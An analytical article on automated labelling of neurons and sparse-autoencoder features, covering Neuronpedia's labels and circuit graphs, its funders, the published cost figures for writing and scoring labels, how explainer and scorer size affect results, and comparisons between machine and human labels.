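Besides the label, a feature's page shows the excerpts with the highest activations, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, its density, the data behind the page and similar features. These can be informative even without a label. For example, the ten tokens that one unlabelled feature suppresses most are all forms of "explain" or "explanation", one of them in Spanish. The June and general prompts would not reveal this pattern to the explainer, because they include the promoted tokens but not the suppressed ones.

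For many models, users can also enter their own text and see whether the feature is active on it. Lin and Bloom considered this crucial because a feature's top excerpts can be misleading. Lin tested an SAE feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with z on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it was active on every one. That shows excellent recall for the label "starts with z", at least on single words. Checking precision would also require testing words that begin with other letters.

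Neuronpedia doesn't offer live testing for every model. In 2025, its *gemma-3-1b* page let users search labels but not run the model. Where the site does run a model, it may also let users steer it by strengthening or suppressing a feature and comparing the output. Steering is the more relevant test for a label like "say 8", which describes the feature's effect on output.

These checks matter most for circuit graphs, also called attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced one next token. A graph's nodes include the features active on the prompt, and its links estimate how much each feature contributed to the others and to the output. Since 2025, Neuronpedia has generated these graphs on request, using an open library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Hovering over a node shows its label. For Gemma 2 2B's transcoders in layers 16 to 25, the default label has come from the June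 2025 method.

A wrong label doesn't alter the graph, because the links come from the model's computation, but it can change how a person reads the graph. Suppose feature 14,110 contributes to the answer in a graph for "5 + 3 =". A reader who saw the label "citation numbers" would probably leave the feature out as noise, whereas the label "say 8" would make it look like part of the sum. The new label could also mislead a reader if the feature were weakly active in a graph about something else. The reader might conclude that 8 was a candidate answer, although the label may not apply to weak activations.

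A very short label can mislead even when it is accurate. One feature in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B has the label "in" on Neuronpedia. The tokens it promotes include "general", "terms" and "all", so the feature may help the model complete phrases such as "in general" and "in terms of". Someone who sees only the label might think the feature recognises a preposition or makes the model write "in". The explainer wrote the label from a simpler prompt, described on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* page, that doesn't include the promoted tokens.

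Readers usually simplify a large graph by grouping related nodes, so one bad label can put a feature in the wrong group and distort the summary. Since November 2025, users have been able to download a graph with its labels, which is convenient for automated analysis but makes it easier to use the labels without opening the features' pages.

### Funders and suppliers

Neuronpedia began with little money. Its first short-term grants, including $2,500 from Manifund, had run out by February 2024, and Lin was paying for the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from AI, then funded it for a year. The site belongs to Decode, a small organisation that also maintains SAELens. Decode accepts public donations through a host called Ashgro, according to its fundraising page, *Decode*. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, the AI safety fund AISTOF and Anthropic among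 its supporters.

Anthropic is therefore both a funder of the site and one of its main sources of research. It worked with Neuronpedia on the circuit graphs and the natural language autoencoders, and the June labelling method imitates Anthropic's. Google DeepMind supplied both versions of Gemma Scope, and OpenAI supplied the data and code behind the original site. The explainers have also mostly been models from these three companies.

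Because Lin released the code and data, others could run a copy of the site and relabel the same features with a different explainer if a funder withdrew or objected to a result. Outsiders can also repeat most of the work on open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama. They can't reproduce Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, which Neuronpedia displays, because Anthropic doesn't share that model's weights.

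The site depends more heavily on the companies for features to label. Few other groups could afford to train SAEs for every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2. Yet in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the same team said it had made fundamental research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority. If it stops releasing SAEs, Neuronpedia will have to rely on independent researchers, whose recent SAEs have mostly covered one layer per model.

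## What it costs to label a neuron or feature

Some published cost figures cover only writing a label or only testing it, and others cover both. Transluce's figure also covers 50 candidate labels per neuron, while most others cover one.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, at one price for tokens the model reads and a higher price for tokens it writes:

cost = P_in × T_in + P_out × T_out

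Nearly all the cost of a label comes from the model reading the prompt, because the label itself is short. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which compares ordinary labels with labels in a structured pattern language, reports 1,376 tokens for an OpenAI-style prompt and nine for the label. At the time, GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, so each label cost $0.00021. The same label cost $0.0035 with the larger GPT-4o.

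A label costs more if the explainer works on it for longer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes several labels, tests them with new prompts and revises them. With GPT-4o mini, this cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a label written in one attempt. With frontier models, it cost up to $0.13 per feature.

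### The published figures on one scale

The table converts the main published figures to dollars per neuron or feature.

| What the figure includes | Model | Source | Dollars each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one label | GPT-4o mini | EleutherAI | 0.00016 |
| Writing one label | Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | 0.0002 |
| Writing one label, OpenAI-style prompt | GPT-4o mini | *Semantic Regexes* | 0.00021 |
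| Writing one label | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EleutherAI | 0.0034 |
| Writing one label, OpenAI-style prompt | GPT-4o | *Semantic Regexes* | 0.0035 |
| Writing one label with an agent | GPT-4o mini | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | 0.006 |
| Writing one label, OpenAI's prompt (share of a larger total) | GPT-4, 2023 | Lee and colleagues | 0.07 |
| Writing 50 candidates | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini | Choi and colleagues | 0.035 |
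| Embedding score, 100 excerpts | Embedding model | Paulo and colleagues | 0.0005 |
| Detection, 100 excerpts | Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | 0.0059 |
| Fuzzing, 100 excerpts | Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | 0.0068 |
| Simulation | Jev, a commercial scorer | Chen | 0.0093 |
| Simulation of 50 candidates, 25 excerpts each | Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Choi and colleagues | 0.011 |
| Simulation of one label (share of a larger total) | GPT-3.5 | Lee and colleagues | 0.016 |
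| Simulation all at once, 100 excerpts | Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | 0.036 |
| Simulation token by token, 100 excerpts | Llama 70B | Paulo and colleagues | 0.19 |
| Simulation token by token, 100 excerpts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paulo and colleagues | 2.19 |
| One label and a yes-or-no test on five excerpts | Llama 3.1 | EleutherAI | 0.0009 |
| One label and a yes-or-no test on five excerpts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EleutherAI | 0.0057 |
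| Writing and simulating 50 candidates | Both of Transluce's models | Choi and colleagues | 0.046 |
| "Prior methods", writing and scoring | Claude | EleutherAI | 0.13 |

None of these figures includes staff time, and most are estimates from token counts. Only Transluce's figure is for money spent on a complete database.

### What Transluce's five cents paid for

Choi and colleagues spent $15,951 on writing labels and $5,174 on scoring them by simulation, a total of $21,125 for 458,752 neurons, or $0.046 per neuron. With 25 candidate labels for each sign of activation, that is about $0.0009 per candidate, of which $0.0007 is for writing and $0.0002 for scoring.

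The explainer processed 50.8 billion input tokens and generated 595 million output tokens, or about 2,200 input and 26 output tokens per candidate. At GPT-4o mini's ordinary prices this would have cost $7,976, exactly half of what Transluce paid, presumably because OpenAI charged double to run a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning still saved money, because reaching the same scores with ordinary GPT-4o mini would have taken three times as many candidates and cost nearly twice as much in total.

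The $21,125 excludes training the simulator and the explainers, which was probably cheap. Training the simulator took about 117,000 excerpts, compared with more than 570 million for scoring the candidates. The total also excludes a larger cost, running Llama to find exemplars. Processing roughly 54 billion tokens of excerpts with the simulator, which is the same size as Llama, cost $5,174. At that rate, running Llama on 10 billion tokens of web text would add about $950, or 0.2 cents per neuron. The prompt experiments and everyone's pay are also excluded, and a few months of one researcher's salary could exceed $21,125.

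Labelling by hand would cost far more. The person who wrote labels for Transluce's comparison took 3.6 minutes per neuron, labelling only one sign of its activation. At $20 an hour, that is $1.20 per label, compared with 2.3 cents for the pipeline.

### Why testing costs EleutherAI more than writing

For Paulo and colleagues, scoring labels costs much more than writing them. They estimate that writing costs $200 per million labels, or $20 for 100,000. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts per feature costs $588 with detection, where a model judges whole excerpts, and $676 with fuzzing, where it judges marked tokens. Either test costs about 30 times as much as writing the labels, and running both costs about 60 times as much.

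The explainer takes one prompt per label, but the scorer takes 20 prompts for 100 excerpts because it receives them in groups of five. Each scoring prompt repeats the same instructions and worked examples, which make up 14,200 of the 19,600 tokens that fuzzing reads per feature. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but Paulo and colleagues left this discount out of their estimates.

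But the $200 looks too low. The explainer reads 40 exemplars of 32 tokens, which is 1,280 tokens per label before any instructions. At the roughly $0.34 per million tokens implied by the scoring figures, the exemplars alone would cost $435 per million labels. Detection would then cost at most 14 times as much as writing the labels, and fuzzing at most 16 times.

Scoring the labels takes up most of the budget for a large set of SAEs. At the published rates, one label for each of Gemma Scope 2's 64 million features would cost about $13,000, and testing every label with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $809,000.

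Simulation costs even more. With Llama 70B, it costs $3,600 per 100,000 features if the scorer predicts all the activations in one pass, and $18,700 if it writes them token by token. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the token-by-token version costs $219,100. Paulo and colleagues also give a figure of $31,500 for Claude in one pass, but that method needs log-probabilities, which outside users couldn't get from Claude.

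EleutherAI's researchers argue that the fairest comparison is between Llama running the yes-or-no tests (detection and fuzzing) and Claude running simulation, because Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama, while the two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores. Detection with Llama is more than 370 times cheaper than token-by-token simulation with Claude. When Llama runs both, detection is about 32 times cheaper than token-by-token simulation and six times cheaper than simulating all the tokens at once.

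### Where the $200,000 comparison comes from

The most quoted saving comes from EleutherAI's 2024 post, which estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with "~$200k" for prior methods. The last figure is EleutherAI's estimate of what the older method would cost at Claude's prices, not OpenAI's bill, since the LessWrong version of the post, *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (kh4dien, 2024), gives it as the cost "with Claude".

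OpenAI did not publish the cost of its project, saying only that the procedure was "quite compute intensive". It labelled about a fifth as many units as EleutherAI's example covers.

The post's table doesn't quite support the estimate. For a million features with Claude, it gives $3,400 for writing labels and $96,000 for simulation, or about $149,000 for 1.5 million. The simulation's token counts also match the token-by-token method, whereas OpenAI had used the cheaper all-at-once prompt. At Claude's later all-at-once price, the total would have been about $29,000. The comparison is still fair for an outsider who wanted to use Claude, since only the slower method was available, but it overstates the saving over what OpenAI actually did.

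The $1,300 figure also doesn't cover scoring as thorough as EleutherAI's own. EleutherAI's token counts for scoring cover only five excerpts, and the Claude total of $8,500 is close to the price of one label and one five-excerpt test per feature. In its experiments, EleutherAI used 70 excerpts for detection and another 70 for fuzzing. Scoring all 1.5 million features that thoroughly with Llama would have cost about $17,000 in total.

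Later papers have repeated the comparison without these details. Zhang and Wang give a cost of $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for "prior methods using closed-source models". They also repeat the claim that detection and fuzzing run 17 times faster than simulation. EleutherAI had explained that its simulations were especially slow because it used extra software to force the model to write its answers in a valid format, so part of the speed difference is not due to the scoring method.

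### What makes the newer pipelines cheaper

The earliest saving came from shorter prompts. Lee and colleagues kept OpenAI's worked examples but changed the layout of the exemplars, and measured the average prompt length across 50 neurons.

| Layout of the exemplars | Tokens per prompt | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's list of tokens and activations | 2,338 | – |
| Plain text, active tokens in brackets | 886 | 2.64 times |
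| Plain text, then a list of active tokens | 959 | 2.44 times |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 2.27 times |
| Brackets and list with activation values | 1,360 | 1.72 times |

The cheaper prompt didn't reduce label quality. Five of the researchers rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced them, giving 240 ratings per layout for each explainer. With GPT-3.5, the plain text and list averaged 4.31, compared with 3.49 for OpenAI's layout. With GPT-4, the averages were 4.40 and 4.37, too close to favour either layout. Raters who had designed the new layouts may have recognised their style, but the simulation scores followed the same pattern. Adding the brackets or the activation values to the list gave no consistent benefit to justify the extra cost.

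The online post *not all features are created equal* describes a method that uses a small embedding model to select the evidence shown to the explainer, such as only the most active token or a few tokens around it. On 500 features from Gemma 3 27B, this used 60 times fewer tokens than the OpenAI-style prompt and nine times fewer than Neuronpedia's June 2025 prompt. All nine embedding models tested led to higher average fuzzing scores than either prompt. But a prompt can also be too short. For a feature that is active on "big O" notation, which describes how fast an algorithm runs, the method passed on only the letter O, and the explainer labelled the feature as exclamations of surprise or uncertainty.

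Yes-or-no scoring saves more than most layout changes. Detection uses 17,000 input tokens for 100 excerpts, while all-at-once simulation uses 104,900. Much of the difference comes from repeated instructions. If a provider didn't charge for repeated text, the simulation prompt would have only about three times as many billable tokens as either yes-or-no test.

The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of method. GPT-4o costs about 17 times as much as GPT-4o mini for the same label, and detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs more than nine times as much as with Llama 70B. According to EleutherAI's 2024 table, even token-by-token simulation of 1.5 million features would cost about $7,300 with GPT-4o mini, including the labels, which is less than EleutherAI's own pipeline would cost with Claude.

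Transluce's fine-tuned simulator is even cheaper per excerpt. It scores a label on 25 excerpts for $0.00023. At that rate, 100 excerpts would cost about $0.0009, which is a fortieth of the price of all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B and less than a sixth of the price of detection. Transluce's price is for GPU time and EleutherAI's prices are for a commercial service, so they aren't strictly comparable. The simulator also has to be trained, and it may need retraining for units unlike Llama's neurons.

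Researchers can also save money by labelling fewer units with a language model. EleutherAI tested a simple filter for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It selects features with 20 or fewer different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. A list of those tokens may describe such a feature well enough. These features make up a substantial share of those in GPT-2's early layers. A similar filter for features that respond to a position in the text saves almost nothing, because they make up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer.

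### Labelling GPT-2 XL at 2023 and 2025 prices

Lee and colleagues report that writing labels with GPT-4 in all five layouts cost $200 per 1,000 neurons, which implies a price of about $30 per million tokens. OpenAI's layout accounts for $71 of the $200, or about $0.07 per label. At that rate, writing labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL with OpenAI's procedure would have cost a paying customer an estimated $22,000.

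Scoring would have added more. If all-at-once simulation takes 104,900 tokens for 100 excerpts, it takes about 10,500 for ten. At the same price, that would have cost $0.31 per neuron, bringing the total for GPT-2 XL to about $120,000. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI ran its own model, used longer excerpts than Paulo and colleagues, and revised some labels.

At the 2025 price of GPT-4o mini, writing labels from the same prompts would cost about $110 and scoring them about $480, again assuming access to log-probabilities. With GPT-4o, writing would cost about $1,800. For any other model, each dollar charged per million input tokens adds about $720 to the cost of writing one label for every neuron. Most of the saving between $22,000 and $110 therefore depends on whether a small, cheap model can write labels as good as GPT-4's.

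## How large the explainer has to be

OpenAI found that more capable explainers wrote better labels, but scores rose only slowly as the explainer improved. Even a much weaker explainer could not have scored much lower than GPT-4, because GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL averaged only 0.15.

The gap between two explainers also depends on how readable the prompt is. In Lee and colleagues' study, replacing OpenAI's layout with a simpler one removed about nine-tenths of GPT-3.5's disadvantage against GPT-4, assuming the raters applied the scale in the same way to both models. A pipeline may therefore seem to need a larger explainer when a clearer prompt would be enough.

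### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama

EleutherAI first compared explainers in July 2024, on 350 features from an SAE for GPT-2. Labels from better models scored higher on detection and fuzzing, and open models did somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the later paper, Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison on more than 500 features, and Claude's lead over the larger Llama almost disappeared. The table gives median scores, with simulation scores covering only 100 features.

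| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Randomly assigned labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Llama 70B beat Llama 8B by 0.03 to 0.06 on every score. Random labels score about 0.51 on the first three tests, so an explainer's lead over random labels is a better measure of what it contributes. The 8B model's lead was about three-quarters of the 70B model's on fuzzing and nine-tenths on simulation. Scores varied more between features than between explainers. With the 70B model's labels, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86, a range three times as wide as the gap between the two Llamas.

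The near-tie between Claude and Llama 70B doesn't prove that labels stop improving at that size. Paulo and colleagues developed their prompt with Llama, and they acknowledged that Claude's labels might have scored higher with a prompt optimised for Claude. The scores can also miss a difference between labels, because drawing a distinction that the scorer doesn't detect won't raise a label's score. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison can't show how well a current frontier model would do.

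*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found similar average detection scores for Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers. The comparison is fair because Gemini Flash was the scorer for both, but it doesn't test the effect of explainer size, since both models belong to their makers' cheaper ranges.

### The same label with a weaker scorer

A weaker scorer gives the same label a lower score. Paulo and colleagues also compared three models as scorers, again reporting medians.

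| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Claude had a clear advantage over Llama 70B only on simulation, the hardest of the three tasks. Its simulation scores also correlated more strongly with scores on the other two tasks. On 100 features, the Spearman correlation with fuzzing was 0.75 for Claude and 0.69 for Llama, and the correlation with detection was 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Llama. The stronger simulator therefore seems to give labels more accurate scores, as well as higher ones.

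A small scorer can still be useful for ranking labels. EleutherAI found in 2024 that scores from models of different sizes were correlated, and suggested estimating a curve to convert one model's scores into another's. Without such a curve, scores from different scorers aren't directly comparable.

A study that changes the explainer and the scorer together can't tell which one caused a difference. Write s(E, S) for the average score when explainer E writes the labels and scorer S tests them. If a study replaces a large model L with a small model M in both roles, the total change is

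s(L, L) − s(M, M) = [s(L, L) − s(M, L)] + [s(M, L) − s(M, M)]

The first bracket is the loss from worse labels, and the second is the loss from worse scoring. Separating them requires the mixed case s(M, L), in which the small model writes the labels and the large one scores them.

This problem may affect the figures for Llama 8B. Its fuzzing and detection results, including the upper and lower quartiles, are identical in the explainer and scorer comparisons. This could be a coincidence, or both sets of results could come from a single run with the 8B model as both explainer and scorer. In that case, part of the 0.06 drop on fuzzing would come from the scorer, and the 8B model's labels would be better than the first table suggests.

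*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each wrote labels and tested the other's, so neither graded its own work. This is sensible for a study of SAE features, but it wouldn't work for comparing explainers. If Qwen's labels scored higher, Qwen could be the better writer or Mistral the better scorer.

Training can affect a scorer more than size does. Choi and colleagues scored the same labels for 100 neurons with two simulators. The labels averaged 0.61 with Transluce's fine-tuned 8B simulator and 0.38 with Llama 70B, which used OpenAI's prompt and no fine-tuning. The 8B simulator had been trained on similar labels and on activations from the same subject model, while the team hadn't tried to improve the 70B model's prompt. Someone who saw the two averages in separate papers could easily think the labels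 differed greatly in quality.

### What training did for Transluce's small explainer

Training also made up for size in Transluce's explainers. The distilled Llama 8B slightly outscored the distilled GPT-4o-mini whose labels it was trained on. A student model can outscore its teacher because it is trained only on the teacher's best-scoring labels, not its typical output. For a neuron like L31/N8883, the training data would include the label about word fragments but none of the failed attempts. The student therefore gains much of the benefit of sampling and selecting candidates through training.

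The clearest evidence for this is that, after distillation, GPT-4o-mini needed 50 candidates to reach the score that had previously taken about 150. The model stayed the same size, so the improvement must come from training. The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o-mini is harder to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o-mini's size and Llama learned from labels that had been through a second round of selection.

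None of this shows that an 8B model would be good enough without fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues report no scores for Llama 8B as an explainer before fine-tuning. Its training labels also depended on GPT-4o-mini, which had to find the patterns and describe them before the simulator could select the best descriptions. If the team used both positive and negative activations for each of the 8,000 training neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 400,000 candidates to produce Llama's training set. The closest evidence is Paulo and colleagues' comparison, in which an 8B explainer without fine-tuning scored below the 70B model on every test.

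The advantage may also be partly specific to Transluce's simulator, which the team used both to select the training labels and to grade the finished explainers. The team checked other results with the prompted 70B simulator, but not the comparison between the distilled explainers.

### Models trained to explain their own features

Transluce's Llama explainer reads excerpts of text, so being the same model as the subject gives it no special access. Li and colleagues instead trained explainers to read a feature's direction, a list of numbers that has meaning only inside the subject model. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations would do so more accurately than other models trained for the same task, because it already uses those numbers.

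To test it, they trained five models to label SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-8B and Llama 70B needed a translation step, so the researchers gave each a matrix Π that converts a direction *v* into a list Π*v* that the explainer can read as a token. For Qwen, Π started from random numbers and learned along with the explainer. For Llama 70B, they tried both this and a version that first trained Π on ordinary text to minimise

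‖h_E − Π h_S‖

Here h_S denotes the subject model's activations at a token and h_E denotes the explainer's. This trains Π on how the two models represent the same text before the explainer learns to write labels.

The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features kept out of training. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new label matched the one on Neuronpedia, from 0 to 1, and a simulator scored the new labels against real activations. The last column gives simulation scores for complete activation lists taken from the model at single tokens, which are unlike the features used in training.

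| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia | Simulation, features | Simulation, complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random Π | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained Π | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

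The 70B model never clearly beat the 8B model, and it did much worse on complete activations. Pre-training Π closed most of the gap on features, so the larger model's main difficulty was probably reading the directions rather than describing what they meant. The untrained 8B model did much worse than the trained one on features, even though the researchers inserted each direction at five strengths and counted only the best result.

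The results support a weaker version of the privileged access hypothesis. The older Llama 3 8B did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, so an explainer seems to need representations similar to the subject's, but it needn't be the same model. Qwen's lower scores are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't try a pre-trained Π for it. Pre-training raised Llama 70B's simulation score on features by about 0.06, more than the 0.045 gap between Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B.

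Similarity also reduced the number of labels needed for training. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% and 80% of its final results on the two tests with held-out features, while Qwen reached only 35% and 24% of its own.

The training labels were often a bigger problem than the explainer. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4.1-mini scored the trained explainer's label zero. They blamed a wrong or unclear Neuronpedia label in about 44% of cases and an ordinary mistake by the explainer in about 27%. Most of the rest involved features active too rarely to describe well. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label described computational processes, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

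Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained explainers of three sizes from Google's Gemma 3 family. They add a feature's direction to the explainer's own activations partway through the model, while it reads a fixed prompt asking for a label:

h′ = h + α n̄ v / ‖v‖

Here *h* is the explainer's activation vector at one token of the prompt, n̄ is the average length of such vectors, and α sets how strongly the direction *v* affects *h*. Training changes only the layers after this point. Each explainer was trained on 12,000 Neuronpedia labels for features of its own model. A judge model then checked whether the explainer's labels for 1,000 other features agreed with Neuronpedia's.

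| Explainer | Agreement, early layer | Agreement, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 24.5% |

Larger explainers did better, but each row also has a different set of features. Meng and colleagues ran another experiment that helps separate the effects of size and features, using a matrix much like Π to let the 27B explainer label the smaller models' features. On the 1B model's features, it agreed with Neuronpedia 18.2% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the 1B explainer. On the 4B model's features, it agreed 32.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for the 4B explainer. The 27B explainer had also trained on twice as many labels as the small explainers in this test. Most of the apparent benefit of size therefore disappeared when the features stayed the same, although the matrix may have lost information that a larger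 explainer could have used.

Training had a much larger effect. Without it, the 27B model agreed with Neuronpedia on only 1.6% of its own early-layer features, compared with 36.4% after training on 1,500 labels and 52.3% after training on 48,000. The model had only a direction to work from here and no exemplars, so the 1.6% doesn't mean that an untrained 27B model would be a poor explainer in an ordinary pipeline.

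These explainers save work on new features, but they still depend on labels that other models wrote from exemplars. Meng and colleagues also used a language model to remove unreliable labels before training, and they say that producing the filtered set takes a lot of compute.

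## How the labels compare with people's and with OpenAI's

OpenAI, EleutherAI and Transluce each compared their pipeline's labels with labels that people wrote. OpenAI found GPT-4's labels worse, EleutherAI found the two about equal, and Transluce found its own slightly better.

### Three comparisons with human writers

OpenAI hired contractors to write labels. According to the credits of Bills and colleagues' paper, contractors also evaluated labels, and two of the researchers had earlier set up a comparison with labels written by researchers. OpenAI concluded that even GPT-4's labels were worse than people's, and took this as a sign that there was room to improve. GPT-4 also did worse than people as a simulator. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger models simulated better, but that none had reached human performance.

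In EleutherAI's small comparison, Gonçalo Paulo labelled 35 features from an SAE for GPT-2, and each model labelled 350. EleutherAI scored all the labels with detection and fuzzing and judged the human and model labels similar. In the group's later tests, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.14 and an uncertainty of about 0.05 in either direction for an average over 35 labels. The comparison can't rule out a difference nearly as large as the one between Llama 70B and Llama 8B as explainers. EleutherAI also cautioned that people don't always write labels to score well on these tests, and that the labels people find good may need a different test.

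Transluce's design was the most careful. Four experts each labelled several random neurons, and the one whose labels scored consistently higher, an author of the paper, then labelled 100 more. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues randomly chose either the positive or the negative activations and gave the annotator the same exemplars as the explainer. The annotator couldn't see the machine's labels, but could score a draft with the simulator and revise it, and wrote an average of three drafts per neuron. For both the annotator and the explainer, the team kept the label with the best validation score, then graded it on test excerpts that weren't used to choose it.

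| Simulator | Transluce's labels | Human's labels | Neurons where Transluce's label won | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two writers were equally good on average. Calculating back from the p-values gives a probable range for the true lead of 0.04 to 0.08 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.01 to 0.07 with the prompted one.

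### What Transluce's lead over a person supports

Two parts of the design favoured the human annotator. The team chose the highest-scoring of four experts, so the annotator was already good at writing labels that suited the simulator. The annotator could also see the score while revising, which few people who label neurons can do. A typical researcher without this feedback would probably have scored below 0.55.

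The machine had 25 candidates against the person's three. Some of its lead must come from the extra candidates, since the average best score rises with every one added. Choi and colleagues didn't report how the machine's best of three would have compared. Counting all 25 attempts as part of the method is reasonable when deciding how to fill a database, because each costs a tenth of a cent while a human draft takes more than a minute. But a fair test of whether the explainer understands exemplars better than a person does would give both the same number of attempts.

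The simulator's training also favoured the machine's labels. It was trained on labels from a similar explainer, so it may have predicted better from that explainer's wording than from a person's. One neuron in the paper responds to text about reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Both labels name the subject and add examples, three in the machine's and seven in the human's. The machine's label scored 0.83 and the human's 0.74, a larger gap than the average lead, though most readers would take the labels to mean the same thing. The human's examples include general words such as "efficiency" and "training", which may have led the simulator to predict activity in the wrong places. The machine's wording may also just have been closer to the labels used to train the simulator.

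The second row of the table partly addresses this concern. Llama 70B had not trained on the pipeline's labels, so it couldn't have picked up the explainer's habits that way. It still scored the machine's labels about 12% higher than the person's, compared with 11% for the fine-tuned simulator. But the fine-tuned simulator had already picked the machine's labels from sets of candidates. Both simulators are also language models, which may find another model's wording easier to apply than a person's. To settle the question, people would have to rate the two sets of labels without knowing who wrote which, as Lee and colleagues did for prompt layouts.

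The result therefore suggests that, for a neuron's strongest activations, which make up most of the test, Transluce's labels help a language model predict activity at least as well as labels a skilled person writes in under four minutes. It doesn't show that Transluce's labels are more helpful to a human reader, or that a person with an hour per neuron couldn't do better.

Evidence from other methods is mixed. In Neuronpedia's labelling game, about half of the players' labels outscored GPT-4's. Atkinson and Feucht describe a 2023 method called Summarize and Score (SASC), which grades a label by having a model write text that fits it and measuring how much more active the unit is on that text than on unrelated text. On features of BERT, an older language model, SASC's labels scored higher than people's. They also describe MAIA, an agent that runs its own experiments on image models. On artificial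 neurons whose correct labels the researchers knew, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to people's. Machine labels can match human ones on tests other than simulation, although neither SASC nor MAIA is one of the open pipelines.

### Can 0.61 be set beside OpenAI's 0.15?

Transluce's labels averaged 0.61 on these 100 neurons, and OpenAI's averaged 0.15 across GPT-2 XL. In both cases, a label's score is a single correlation over the tokens of all the test excerpts, but nearly all the inputs to that correlation differed.

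| | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Text searched for excerpts | 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens | A million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text |
| Activations labelled | Positive | Positive and negative, separately |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini |
| Layout of exemplars | List of tokens and activations | Text with active tokens marked |
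| Selection | One label, sometimes revised | Best of 25 |
| Test excerpts | Five top excerpts and some random ones | 20 top excerpts and five random ones |
| Simulator | Prompted GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Llama 8B |

Replacing only the simulator lowered Transluce's average from 0.61 to 0.38, which halved the 0.46 gap between its score and OpenAI's. The remaining 0.23 isn't a measure of better labels either, because Transluce and OpenAI still differ in every other row of the table.

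The scores of OpenAI's labels also depend on the simulator. Chen rescored GPT-4's labels for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons on the original excerpts. The same labels averaged 0.125 with a prompted Llama 8B, 0.160 with GPT-4's simulations, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers.

A higher score doesn't always mean that a simulator is better at finding the right tokens. Chen splits the correlation into a part from within excerpts and a part from between them:

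r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

r_w measures how well the simulator predicts which tokens in an excerpt are more active than the others, and r_b measures how well it predicts which excerpts are more active on average. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations. Jev's lead over GPT-4 was 0.037, of which 0.027 came from the between-excerpt part.

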